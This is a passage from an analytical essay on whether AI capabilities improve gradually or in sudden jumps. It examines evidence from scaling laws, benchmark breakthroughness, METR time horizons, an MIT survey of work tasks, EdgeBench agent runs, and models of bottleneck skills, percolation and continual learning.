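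The sizes of the groups gave a rough test of the power law. They should have fallen with a slope of −1.08 on a plot with logarithmic scales, and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two numbers are compatible. But when they tried the method on the parity problem, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is almost twice the gap between prediction and measurement in the language model, so this result only weakly supports the power law.

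Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for jumps during training in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split the combined change in a network's parameters into separate directions, calculated how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each token, and grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times.

They first used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but not the cases in which the model had to carry a one. Only about half of the tokens in the best group involved carrying. When the researchers instead grouped tokens by their loss curves along separate directions, 97% of the tokens in the best group involved carrying. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that shared a grammatical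 pattern, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them. In some of these groups, the loss changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss curve stayed smooth.

These results suggest that even a single token's loss can hide separate events. They are weaker evidence that the events are sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement speeds up most, but a gradual curve also has such a moment. Their count of hidden breakthroughs in the arithmetic model (about 36% of groups) is therefore based on when learning sped up, not how sharply. The jumps in the language model also occurred in pieces of the loss that no user would notice, while the model's success at predicting those words improved more smoothly.

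Minniti and colleagues tried to rebuild a network out of its skills. They trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", using only 300 numbers as examples. From saved copies of the network they extracted 13 candidate skills. A simplified model built from these skills had about 36% as many parameters as the original and chose the same next word 85% of the time. The extraction method assumed that each skill either applies to a prediction or doesn't. It did not require a skill to appear suddenly, but the learning curves still looked step-like. However, naming numbers is a compact procedure that a programmer can write down, and they have not yet tested the method on ordinary language or on large models.

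Sudden success can also follow gradual change inside a network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that slowly build useful internal features while their performance remains poor, and then suddenly master the whole task. This fits a threshold in performance but conflicts with the idea that the underlying knowledge arrives all at once. Researchers who can measure the internal features may therefore get some warning of a jump before test scores rise.

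The best evidence from larger models is about the order in which they learn tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during each model's training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as capitalizing a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 were combinations, such as translating a word and then spelling it backwards.

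The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, then simple operations on words and extracting facts from a passage, and later logic and arithmetic with several steps. This supports the idea that tasks have thresholds in a fairly stable order, even across models trained on different text. However, the agreement disappeared when Liu and colleagues defined the threshold relative to each model's own best score on the task. They also set out to measure the order in which tasks became feasible, not how suddenly this happened, so their results don't show whether the models learned in jumps.

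Some researchers use the quantization model without trying to settle whether it is true. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to reason about what happens when developers run short of new text. If model size and data both limit the number of skills, enlarging the model helps less when data is scarce. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets skills take up different numbers of parameters and shows that the loss still follows nearly the same power law, because only the average number of parameters per skill matters. The quantization model therefore still predicts a smooth fall in loss when skills vary somewhat in size, as long as their sizes are independent of one another.

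### Does smooth loss mean smooth usefulness?

Loss weights each skill by how often it is needed to predict text, which may have little to do with its value to people. Predicting a comma correctly counts as much as predicting the decisive word in a medical diagnosis, and commas are far more common. At the language-model value of α, the 10,000th skill accounts for about 0.0004% of the removable loss. If that skill enabled a model to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, learning it would still barely lower the loss.

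The same arithmetic means that a small, steady fall in loss can accompany a large increase in the number of skills a model has learned. With α = 0.083, doubling the number of skills cuts the remaining loss by only 5.6%, and halving the remaining loss takes more than 4,000 times as many skills.

In the quantization model, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If every skill had the same value, each new one would add the same small amount, so total value would still rise smoothly. Jumps could return if a few rare skills were worth a great deal, or if useful tasks needed many skills at once. Loss curves can't show whether either is true, because they don't measure value.

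Michaud and colleagues suggest using the model to forecast when a particular skill will appear, by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. More useful skills should appear earlier. But these frequencies depend on which data the developer chooses. In one experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on simple tasks and harder tasks that built on them. The network learned the simple tasks first when both kinds appeared about equally often, but learned most of the harder tasks first when those appeared five times as often.

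## How widely are thresholds spread in tests of AI systems?

Tests of AI systems are more relevant to the argument than loss is, because they measure success at tasks that somebody thought worth doing. Averages over many tasks usually rise smoothly in these tests. It is harder to establish how far apart the thresholds are, partly because a test's designers choose how much its tasks differ in difficulty.

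### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the general performance of early language models improved predictably as the models grew, but specific abilities could appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this difference in predictability to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season.

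Another example, the score on the MMLU exam, is itself an average over nearly 16,000 questions. Guessing would give 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Averaging over many questions therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual rise.

However, the models in these examples are far apart in size. The largest GPT-3 is 13 times as big as the next largest, so a steep but gradual rise in between would look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used more closely spaced models to examine tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden gains. The apparent jumps became smooth S-curves. Results from models that did slightly better than chance were often enough to forecast where a curve would turn upwards.

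Those tasks came from BIG-bench, a large collection contributed by many researchers. The BIG-bench paper introduced a measure of suddenness called "breakthroughness", whose formula appears in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). For a task on which larger models do better, it is

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring model sizes).

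Breakthroughness depends heavily on which models researchers test. Suppose five models of increasing size score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80%. The total rise of 80 points is 80 times the typical step of 1 point, so breakthroughness is 80. A steady climb of 20 points per step would give 4. If researchers add three models between the last two, and these score 20, 40 and 60%, the typical step becomes 17 points and breakthroughness drops to 4.7, although the task and the original models are the same.

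Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network to predict scores on BIG-bench, using results from 51 models. Its inputs were the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The predictions were typically off by less than 5 points out of 100. They explained 95% of the variation in scores overall and 94% on tasks known for sudden gains, but only 86% when the network had not seen that combination of model family and task in training.

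One arithmetic task with high breakthroughness was among the easiest to predict. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data already included the jump, either in other models or with a different number of worked examples. If so, a task's threshold is fairly stable across model families, but predicting the jump still requires someone to have observed it first. David Owen's 2024 paper on predicting benchmark scores also found that average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks.

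### Why do jagged runs average out?

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, July 2026) tracked five models hour by hour as they worked as agents on 134 long tasks in software engineering, science, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed 57 hours on average for the tasks with recorded times. Each model attempted each task three times, for 12 hours per attempt. Including some longer runs, the total was about 38,000 hours.

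Scores on some tasks rose steadily, while scores on others stayed flat for hours and then jumped. In one run, an agent tried to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave from raw detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, and that score climbed from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 in uneven jumps.

The average over all 134 tasks followed a smooth S-curve for every model:

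average score after t hours = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

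The fit also became steadily more precise as the number of tasks averaged rose from one to 134. We would expect this if tasks jump at different times. If most tasks had jumped in the same hour, adding more would not have smoothed the average.

But the horizontal axis of these curves is hours of work, not capability. If an agent makes a breakthrough on one task in the third hour and on another in the ninth, the tasks take that agent different amounts of time, but they don't necessarily require different levels of capability.

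The scoring also makes a smooth curve more likely. ByteDance Seed recorded the best score so far, so the curve doesn't show setbacks. An agent can also improve its best score by luck over many tries. To check this, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour attempts on 17 tasks. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so the agent did learn from experience, but repeated tries alone produced much of the score.

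Several S-curves fitted almost equally well, so the close fit is weak evidence for any particular explanation of the curve. The typical error was 0.390 points for the chosen curve and 0.398 for one based on the normal distribution, the kind Bliss used for poisons.

ByteDance's own explanation treats each task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier. A working program makes debugging possible, for example, and one lemma helps to prove the next. If x is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached, the theory says that

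rate of progress = β · x · (1 − x),

where the rate is per unit of the logarithm of time. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to achieve.

The proof that the average over many tasks follows the same curve requires the tasks to have similar values of β and similar midpoints, meaning that the agent gets halfway on each task at about the same time. In the argument about task thresholds, by contrast, the total is smooth because the thresholds are far apart. Widely scattered midpoints could also give a smooth average, but it would be shallower and might not match this formula. ByteDance lists scattered midpoints and strong bottlenecks among the conditions that could make its law fail, so the fit is not evidence of a wide threshold spread.

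Comparing the five models is more informative about capability. These are their average scores after 12 hours on all the tasks and on two of the six groups:

| Model | All 134 tasks | Professional work (19 tasks) | Formal mathematics (13 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 43.5 | 24.6 |
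| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 37.0 | 14.1 |

Between the weakest and strongest models, the score rises by 10 points in professional work and by 41 in formal mathematics. Over this range, the mathematics thresholds seem to lie much closer together. But 13 tasks is a small sample, and differences in how graders award partial credit may explain some of the gap. GLM-5.1 beats GPT-5.4 at professional work but does far worse at mathematics, so a single scale of capability doesn't fully describe the differences between the models.

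### How quickly does success fall as tasks get longer?

Measuring the spread of thresholds requires a scale of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, tested 11 leading models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

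METR's tasks range from those that take a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of several files probably contains a password, to those that take eight hours or more. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said a doubling time of four months had fitted better since 2024.

Task lengths from three seconds to eight hours span roughly 13 doublings. The 50% horizon would take nearly eight years to cover that range if it doubled every seven months, and more than four years if it doubled every four months. The spread is wide because METR wanted a measure that would last, and deliberately included both very short and very long tasks. Rein explains that most benchmarks contain tasks of fairly similar difficulty, so they cannot track progress for very long.

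The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI struggles with some simple puzzles about space or physics, but can quickly do other tasks that would take a person extremely long. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan says that METR also rated how "messy" each task is, and that these ratings helped predict success better than length alone. Rein agrees that length explains only part of the variation, but warns that people disagree about which tasks are messy.

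Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main statistical model estimates a separate difficulty for each task, which serves as its threshold. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate this relationship from the data, and their model predicted success on held-back tasks better than METR's method did.

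Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Moving a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Thresholds are mildly clustered in that range, so a steady rise in capability would move the horizon through it quickly. The tasks there would not all flip together, though, because tasks of the same length still differ in difficulty.

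### Do ordinary work tasks show the same pattern?

METR's tasks mostly involve software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, covers a much broader range of work. The title refers to two ways automation could spread. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length, then does the same for longer tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at tasks of every length.

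The researchers started from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to write specific examples of them. The results cover 12,078 examples from 6,648 tasks. For each example, five language models from a pool of 41 each wrote an answer. A person with experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without changes.

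Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers passed. Leading models released in the second quarter of 2024 passed about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, leading models passed more than 70%.

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The estimated slope is −0.27, meaning that the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's software data and got −1.08, which they treat as a change per tenfold increase. If it were per doubling, the difference between the two slopes would be even greater. METR's published coefficients need converting before they can be compared with these slopes, because METR's formula uses doublings and gives each model its own slope.

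Suppose a system succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks. It would succeed at 53% of ten-hour tasks under the MIT slope and 34% under the METR slope.

The researchers consider several explanations for the difference:

- **Very short tasks.** METR includes tasks that take only seconds, which AI almost always gets right. But leaving out the shortest ones only changed the METR slope from −1.08 to −0.99.
- **Errors in the workers' time estimates.** Errors like these flatten a slope. To explain the whole difference, though, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.
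- **Combining many models.** This could hide steep slopes for individual models. But when the researchers analysed the models separately, few had a noticeably steeper slope, and none was close to METR's.
- **The kind of task.** METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, such as finding a bug. Many office tasks have a range of acceptable answers.

They think the last explanation may be the most important, and *BRIDGE* (2026) offers some support for it. The paper estimated how sharply benchmarks separate stronger models from weaker ones. METR's tasks scored 3.92 on this measure, while GDPval, a set of professional work products, scored 1.10.

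Inconsistent ratings could also flatten the MIT slope, since one worker's judgement decides whether an answer passes. But even if workers wrongly passed or failed one answer in five at random, a true slope of −1.08 would still appear as about −0.6. To flatten it to −0.27, they would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time.

A flat slope makes time horizons confusing, because a small improvement on all tasks is enough to offset a doubling in length. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's estimate of seven months, mainly because length has so little effect on success in their data. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

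The contrast between waves and tides also matters less for overall capability than for individual workers. If AI masters one-hour tasks almost all at once, then two-hour tasks, then four-hour tasks, overall capability can still rise smoothly as long as tasks vary widely in length. But a worker whose tasks all take about an hour could see AI become able to do most of them within a short time.

### Does a flat slope mean that thresholds are far apart?

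A flat slope means that a task's length is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed. The slope could be flat because tasks of the same length have widely scattered thresholds, or because all tasks have nearly the same threshold regardless of length.

The change over time is better evidence of the spread. Success rates rose by about 10 percentage points in 15 months, with similar gains for tasks ranging from five minutes to 24 hours and for most groups of occupations. If the thresholds were tightly clustered and tasks flipped suddenly, success rates would have shot up as models passed the cluster.

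Among the leading models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% of tasks would take 10.7 years, twice as long as in the smoothest row of the earlier table of threshold spreads. The thresholds would then have a standard deviation of roughly 4.4 years of progress.

That is the combined width from the earlier formula, √(s² + σ²), so it includes gradual improvement on single tasks as well as the threshold spread. Luck in a model's answers and disagreement between raters also add to it. If these three sources make up half of the variance, the thresholds have a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. If they make up nearly all of it, the thresholds could be close together.

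The survey cannot show whether AI improved at individual tasks gradually or suddenly, because each example went to only five of the 41 models and each of those models answered it once. It did not follow any single task from the oldest model to the newest. The average could be the same whether AI gradually became better at drafting a certain kind of letter or went from failing to succeeding in a single release.

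Mertens and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they write that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a single year. They measured broad groups of tasks, such as everything in management or sales, so a narrow set could have flipped without visibly changing those averages.

The survey's design also left out some likely causes of clustering. Each task had to be described in full in a short text, and the models could reply only in text, using at most 700 words. This excluded work that requires opening files, using software or dealing with people over several days, any of which could be a bottleneck shared by many tasks. The newest model in the survey came out in August 2025, so the results don't cover models released in 2026.

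Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, with a slope of −0.32 instead of −0.23. Newer leading models, by contrast, outperformed older ones about equally at all task lengths, with slopes of −0.28 and −0.27. The order in which tasks become feasible may therefore depend partly on how developers improve their models, which would make a single capability scale harder to defend.

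### Can researchers' choices make progress look smoother?

A steady trend can also come from the way researchers work. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of batch normalization, a major advance on ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Removing the technique from later systems would make them much worse, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. If this is usual, a large advance first appears as a small improvement in the record, and other researchers achieve the rest of the gain later.

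Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmark records may be a poor guide to a future when developers invest far more and have different incentives. One commenter replied that developers nearing human-level AI will also work hard for small improvements, so the same smoothing should continue. Another thought the effect adds points to the curve but does little to rule out a jump at the end.

Developers can also smooth progress by choosing which failures to fix. Suppose the most common type of error spoils 10% of attempts, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. Before each release, developers completely fix the most common remaining type, so the total error rate falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If a model's time horizon is inversely proportional to its error rate, the horizon doubles with every release, even though each fix is sudden. This smoothing is real, since users get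 steadily better systems, but it could end if developers found a way to fix many types of error at once.

The spread of thresholds also depends on which tasks a test includes. Ye and colleagues left out tasks on which every model scored zero, which removed the highest thresholds from their data. ByteDance Seed chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which reduces the influence of any single benchmark, but the result still depends on which benchmarks exist.

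The MIT survey comes closest to avoiding this problem, because its tasks come from O\*NET, a database of human work that was not compiled to test AI. But its first screening removed 37% of the tasks, mostly physical work, so it measured the spread only for work that a language model already seemed able to help with.

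## What would make many tasks flip at once?

Tasks with little else in common could become feasible at about the same time if they all depend on one bottleneck skill, such as using software.

Most tasks need several skills. To book a trip, an AI system has to understand the request, use websites, compare prices and remember that the traveller hates early flights. If it is bad at any one of these, the booking goes wrong. The task becomes feasible only when the last of its skills is good enough, so its threshold is the maximum of the thresholds for the separate skills:

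θ_task = the largest of θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_m.

Here θ_1 is the capability level at which the first skill becomes good enough for the task, θ_2 the level for the second, and so on. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research that explains sudden gains in neural networks in this way. In that explanation, a network cannot do well at a combined task until it has learned each part.

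### How big a jump can one shared skill cause?

Imagine 100 tasks, 60 of which need a particular skill, S. Each task has its own threshold, the level at which all the skills it needs other than S are good enough. These thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100, both across all 100 tasks and across the 60 that need S.

Suppose S becomes good enough at level 70. Just before that, the system can do only the 28 tasks that don't need S and whose own thresholds it has passed. When S arrives, another 42 tasks become feasible at once, bringing the total to 70. If S arrives at level 10 instead, the total rises only from 4 to 10. In general, if a share q of the tasks needs S and it arrives at level L, the jump is q × L. A shared skill therefore causes a larger jump when it arrives later, because the system has already passed the individual thresholds of more of the tasks that need it.

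An ordinary test doesn't show how many tasks the system fails only because it lacks skill S. Just below level 70, the system fails 72 tasks. With S it could do 42 of them, and the other 30 would still be too hard, but all 72 look the same in the results. Testers could estimate the number by supplying the missing skill themselves. If S is memory, for example, they could give the system all the relevant background before each task and count how many more tasks it completes.

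The sudden jump also requires all 60 tasks to need the same amount of S. Suppose instead that S becomes good enough for some tasks at level 50, for others at level 90, and for the rest at levels spread evenly in between. The system can then do 20 tasks at level 50, 49 at level 70 and 90 at level 90. Between levels 50 and 90 it gains tasks gradually, but on average more than four times as fast as it did before level 50. If capability rises by ten units a year, this faster period lasts four years.

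Thresholds can bunch together even if no skill matters more than the others. Suppose there are 20 skills, which AI acquires one at a time at regular intervals, and each task needs a random ten of them. A system with 15 skills can do only 1.6% of the tasks. It can do 24% with 18 skills, 50% with 19 and all of them with 20. If each task needs only two skills, a system with 15 skills can do 55% of the tasks, and the last skill adds 10 percentage points.

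Complicated tasks may therefore become feasible late and close together, even though simple ones became feasible steadily. The example exaggerates this clustering by drawing every task from one small pool of skills. If law, medicine and plumbing mostly need different skills, each field's late rise could come at a different time, and the total number of feasible tasks would rise more smoothly.

### Does better reliability unlock many tasks together?

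Nearly every long task requires a system to get through many steps without a fatal mistake. If a task has n steps and each step independently has a chance e of a fatal mistake, the chance of finishing the task is (1 − e)^n. The table gives the error rate per step that produces each of three chances of success.

| Steps in the task | Error rate for 10% success | Error rate for 50% success | Error rate for 90% success |
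|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.69% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.069% | 0.011% |

When many tasks depend on the same per-step reliability, they flip at about the same time only if they have similar lengths. A task with ten times as many steps needs an error rate about ten times lower for the same chance of success. Suppose developers halve the error rate every seven months, which would double the time horizon at the pace METR first measured. A system that finishes half of all 10-step tasks will then take almost four years to finish half of all 1,000-step tasks. But if every task has between 80 and 120 steps, all the thresholds fall within about four months.

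Even tasks of equal length would not flip suddenly. To go from finishing 10% of 100-step tasks to finishing 90%, a system must cut its error rate per step about 22-fold, which takes more than two and a half years at the same pace. The average success rate across the whole set cannot rise faster than the success rate on a single task.

A jump would require the per-step error rate to fall suddenly. If a new method cut errors tenfold, success on 100-step tasks could go from 10% to 80%. Averaging over tasks of widely varying lengths would only partly smooth out the jump. With lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 steps, the same improvement would raise average success from 24% to 69%.

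One way to get such an improvement is to catch mistakes before they do any harm. An agent that makes a mistake on 0.69% of steps finishes half of its 100-step tasks. If it could find and repair 99% of those mistakes, it would finish half of its 10,000-step tasks. So an agent's ability to check its own work could be a bottleneck for many long tasks.

But some work is much easier to check than other work. A programmer can test software in seconds, while a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was sound. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. If ease of checking makes this much difference, task thresholds will be further apart than task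 lengths alone would suggest.

Assuming that mistakes are independent is also a simplification. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may get every later step wrong, and an agent that fails at a step may be able to try again.

### Can skills unlock one another?

Pieces of knowledge can also make one another useful, so no single piece has to be the bottleneck. *Percolation theory*, a branch of mathematics and physics, studies how adding random links between points eventually joins most of them into one network. Lubana and colleagues used it to explain why several abilities might improve together.

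They trained a small language model on an invented language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Sentences had to follow a grammar, and each noun could have only properties that suited its class, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. In 80% of the training examples, the model had to write a valid sentence. In another 10% it had to put a scrambled sentence in order, and in the last 10% it had to write a sentence that included given words.

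The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, with its accuracy rising from almost zero to perfect. Shortly afterwards, it improved suddenly at both of the narrower tasks, mainly on sentences that required only the grammar and these combinations. The maximum rule would predict this, because both tasks depended on the same knowledge.

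The model learned more slowly which descriptions fitted which nouns. Suppose it has read that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be stoic. It could infer that lawyers can be stoic, because a chain of known pairs connects "lawyers" to "stoic". In the percolation theory, a noun and a property belong together if any such chain connects them.

While the model knows few pairs, the words form many small clusters, and each new pair allows only a few new inferences. Later, one pair can join two large clusters. If each contains 40 nouns and 40 properties, joining them adds 3,200 possible combinations. A cluster that includes a large share of the words starts to form when the number of known pairs passes roughly

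√(number of nouns × number of properties).

For one class in the experiment, with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

Percolation produces a sharp bend in the curve, not a jump. In a large network with equal numbers of nouns and properties, the biggest cluster contains almost none of the words at the threshold. It contains 18% of them when there are 10% more known pairs than at the threshold, and 80% when there are twice as many. The share of combinations a learner could infer therefore rises from nearly zero to 64% as the number of known pairs doubles. Whether this seems sudden depends on how long the doubling takes.

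The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training a model needs to reach the threshold. The model's ability to match nouns with descriptions followed this pattern, but the same change delayed improvement on the unscrambling task about eightfold, which Lubana and colleagues could not explain. Knowing when the underlying knowledge connects may therefore not be enough to predict when a model can do a task that uses it.

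The experiment's design also made tasks more likely to flip together. All ten classes were the same size, so the model needed about the same amount of data to connect each one. Real fields of knowledge vary greatly in size and in how often people write about them, so each might connect at a different time. A small example of this appeared in the experiment when Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties. The model took longer to learn those properties, but it learned the grammar and the combinations of subjects and verbs as early as before.

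*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later book on the theory of deep learning, describes a capability as appearing when the regularities that a network has learned join into one large component relevant to the task. Tasks that rely on the same component would flip together, but others could flip years apart. The book also describes a mathematical model of *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. In this model, a network trained on too few kinds of task memorizes them, but with enough kinds it learns to handle new ones. This ability could help with many tasks at once, although neither theory measures how many real tasks would share such a threshold.

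### Do correlated scores mean clustered thresholds?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If a single underlying ability explains most of the differences between models, statisticians call it a *general factor*. A general factor would not by itself make all tasks flip together, because scores can be correlated across tasks even when the tasks' thresholds are far apart.

Height works as a general factor for reaching shelves. A taller person can reach every shelf that a shorter one can, and perhaps more, so success on different shelves is highly correlated. But the shelves can still be at many heights, and a growing child reaches them one at a time.

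Test scores work the same way. Suppose five successive models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on an easy test, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% on a hard one. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but models reach 50% on the easy test four releases before they reach it on the hard one. The 40-point gap separates the thresholds but doesn't affect the correlation, because it is constant.

A general factor removes one source of smoothness. If tasks depend on five unrelated abilities, and each ability jumps at a different time, the total rises in five smaller steps. If all the tasks depend on one ability, a jump in it affects them all at once. The number of tasks gained still depends on how spread out their thresholds are. When the ability jumps by 10 units, a system gains 10 of 100 tasks if the thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 100, but it can gain all 100 if they lie between 45 and 55.

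Evidence of a general factor is therefore relevant to whether underlying capability could jump for every task at once, but it is weak evidence of how far apart the thresholds are. Examining why systems fail is a better way to look for a shared bottleneck. If most failures in very different kinds of work have the same cause, removing it could let systems succeed at many tasks, regardless of how the scores correlate.

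### Could AI be missing one piece?

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply something like the maximum rule to intelligence as a whole, starting from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but it has largely the same parts. Nothing in it looks like a special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans can travel to the Moon.

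Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that many factors may have had to be good enough before they combined into human intelligence. AI could then be ahead of our ancestors on some of these factors and behind on others, and it could improve abruptly once the last one was good enough. Perhaps a dozen factors could be that last one. Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and continuous learning as possibilities, but don't claim to know which it is.

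They also acknowledge that the thresholds may differ for AI. Language and science transformed human life, but AI had some knowledge of both from the start, so neither would necessarily produce the same leap in AI.

The comparison with chimpanzees is hard to interpret because it is a single case and nobody knows how strongly evolution selected for intelligence at each stage. If selection became stronger, intelligence could have risen faster without crossing any threshold. People also had brains like ours for many thousands of years before anybody built a rocket, and much of what made it possible to reach the Moon was knowledge that they built up and passed on.

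A long list of candidate missing pieces doesn't make one big jump more likely either. If a dozen pieces are missing and different tasks need different ones, each new piece will unlock only some of the tasks. For a single piece to cause a large jump, most valuable tasks must need it, their other requirements must already be met, and the piece must work well when it first arrives. We can check these conditions only for a particular candidate.

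### Is learning on the job the bottleneck?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving through experience, could make many tasks flip at once. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for tasks such as tidying up interview transcripts, and rated the models five out of ten at them. A human editor might start no better, but would notice mistakes, learn what the boss likes and improve over several months. A model can adapt within a session, but it loses most of what it learned when the session ends.

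Patel compares the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to a way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play well after only reading the notes. Some of what a worker learns is as hard to put into words as how to play the saxophone.

Patel expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many separate tasks but couldn't build up the background knowledge that employees have. He expected solving continual learning to cause a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models", because copies of one AI could work in many jobs and pool what they learned, which human workers cannot do. At the time, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

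Others disagreed about how hard the problem was. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared Patel's view, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. A reply in the newsletter Interconnects treats this as a problem of building systems around models, and predicts that better management of stored information will help a lot. On that view, a model that can look up the right past notes doesn't need to change its parameters after every experience.

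In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that developers were paying for training environments that taught models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that there would be little point in training these skills in beforehand if a system that learns like a human were close.

### How well can AI learn from experience now?

An article in Lawfare, written by early 2026, reports that models could keep notes during long sessions, but that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. Tests published later that year also kept the models' parameters fixed and examined how well agents could learn by storing notes, files, transcripts and reusable procedures.

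*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) contains 120 tasks based on 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. Every level sets a new assignment that builds on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels but finished all five in only 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the median gain from the feedback and extra attempt was 5.3 percentage points.

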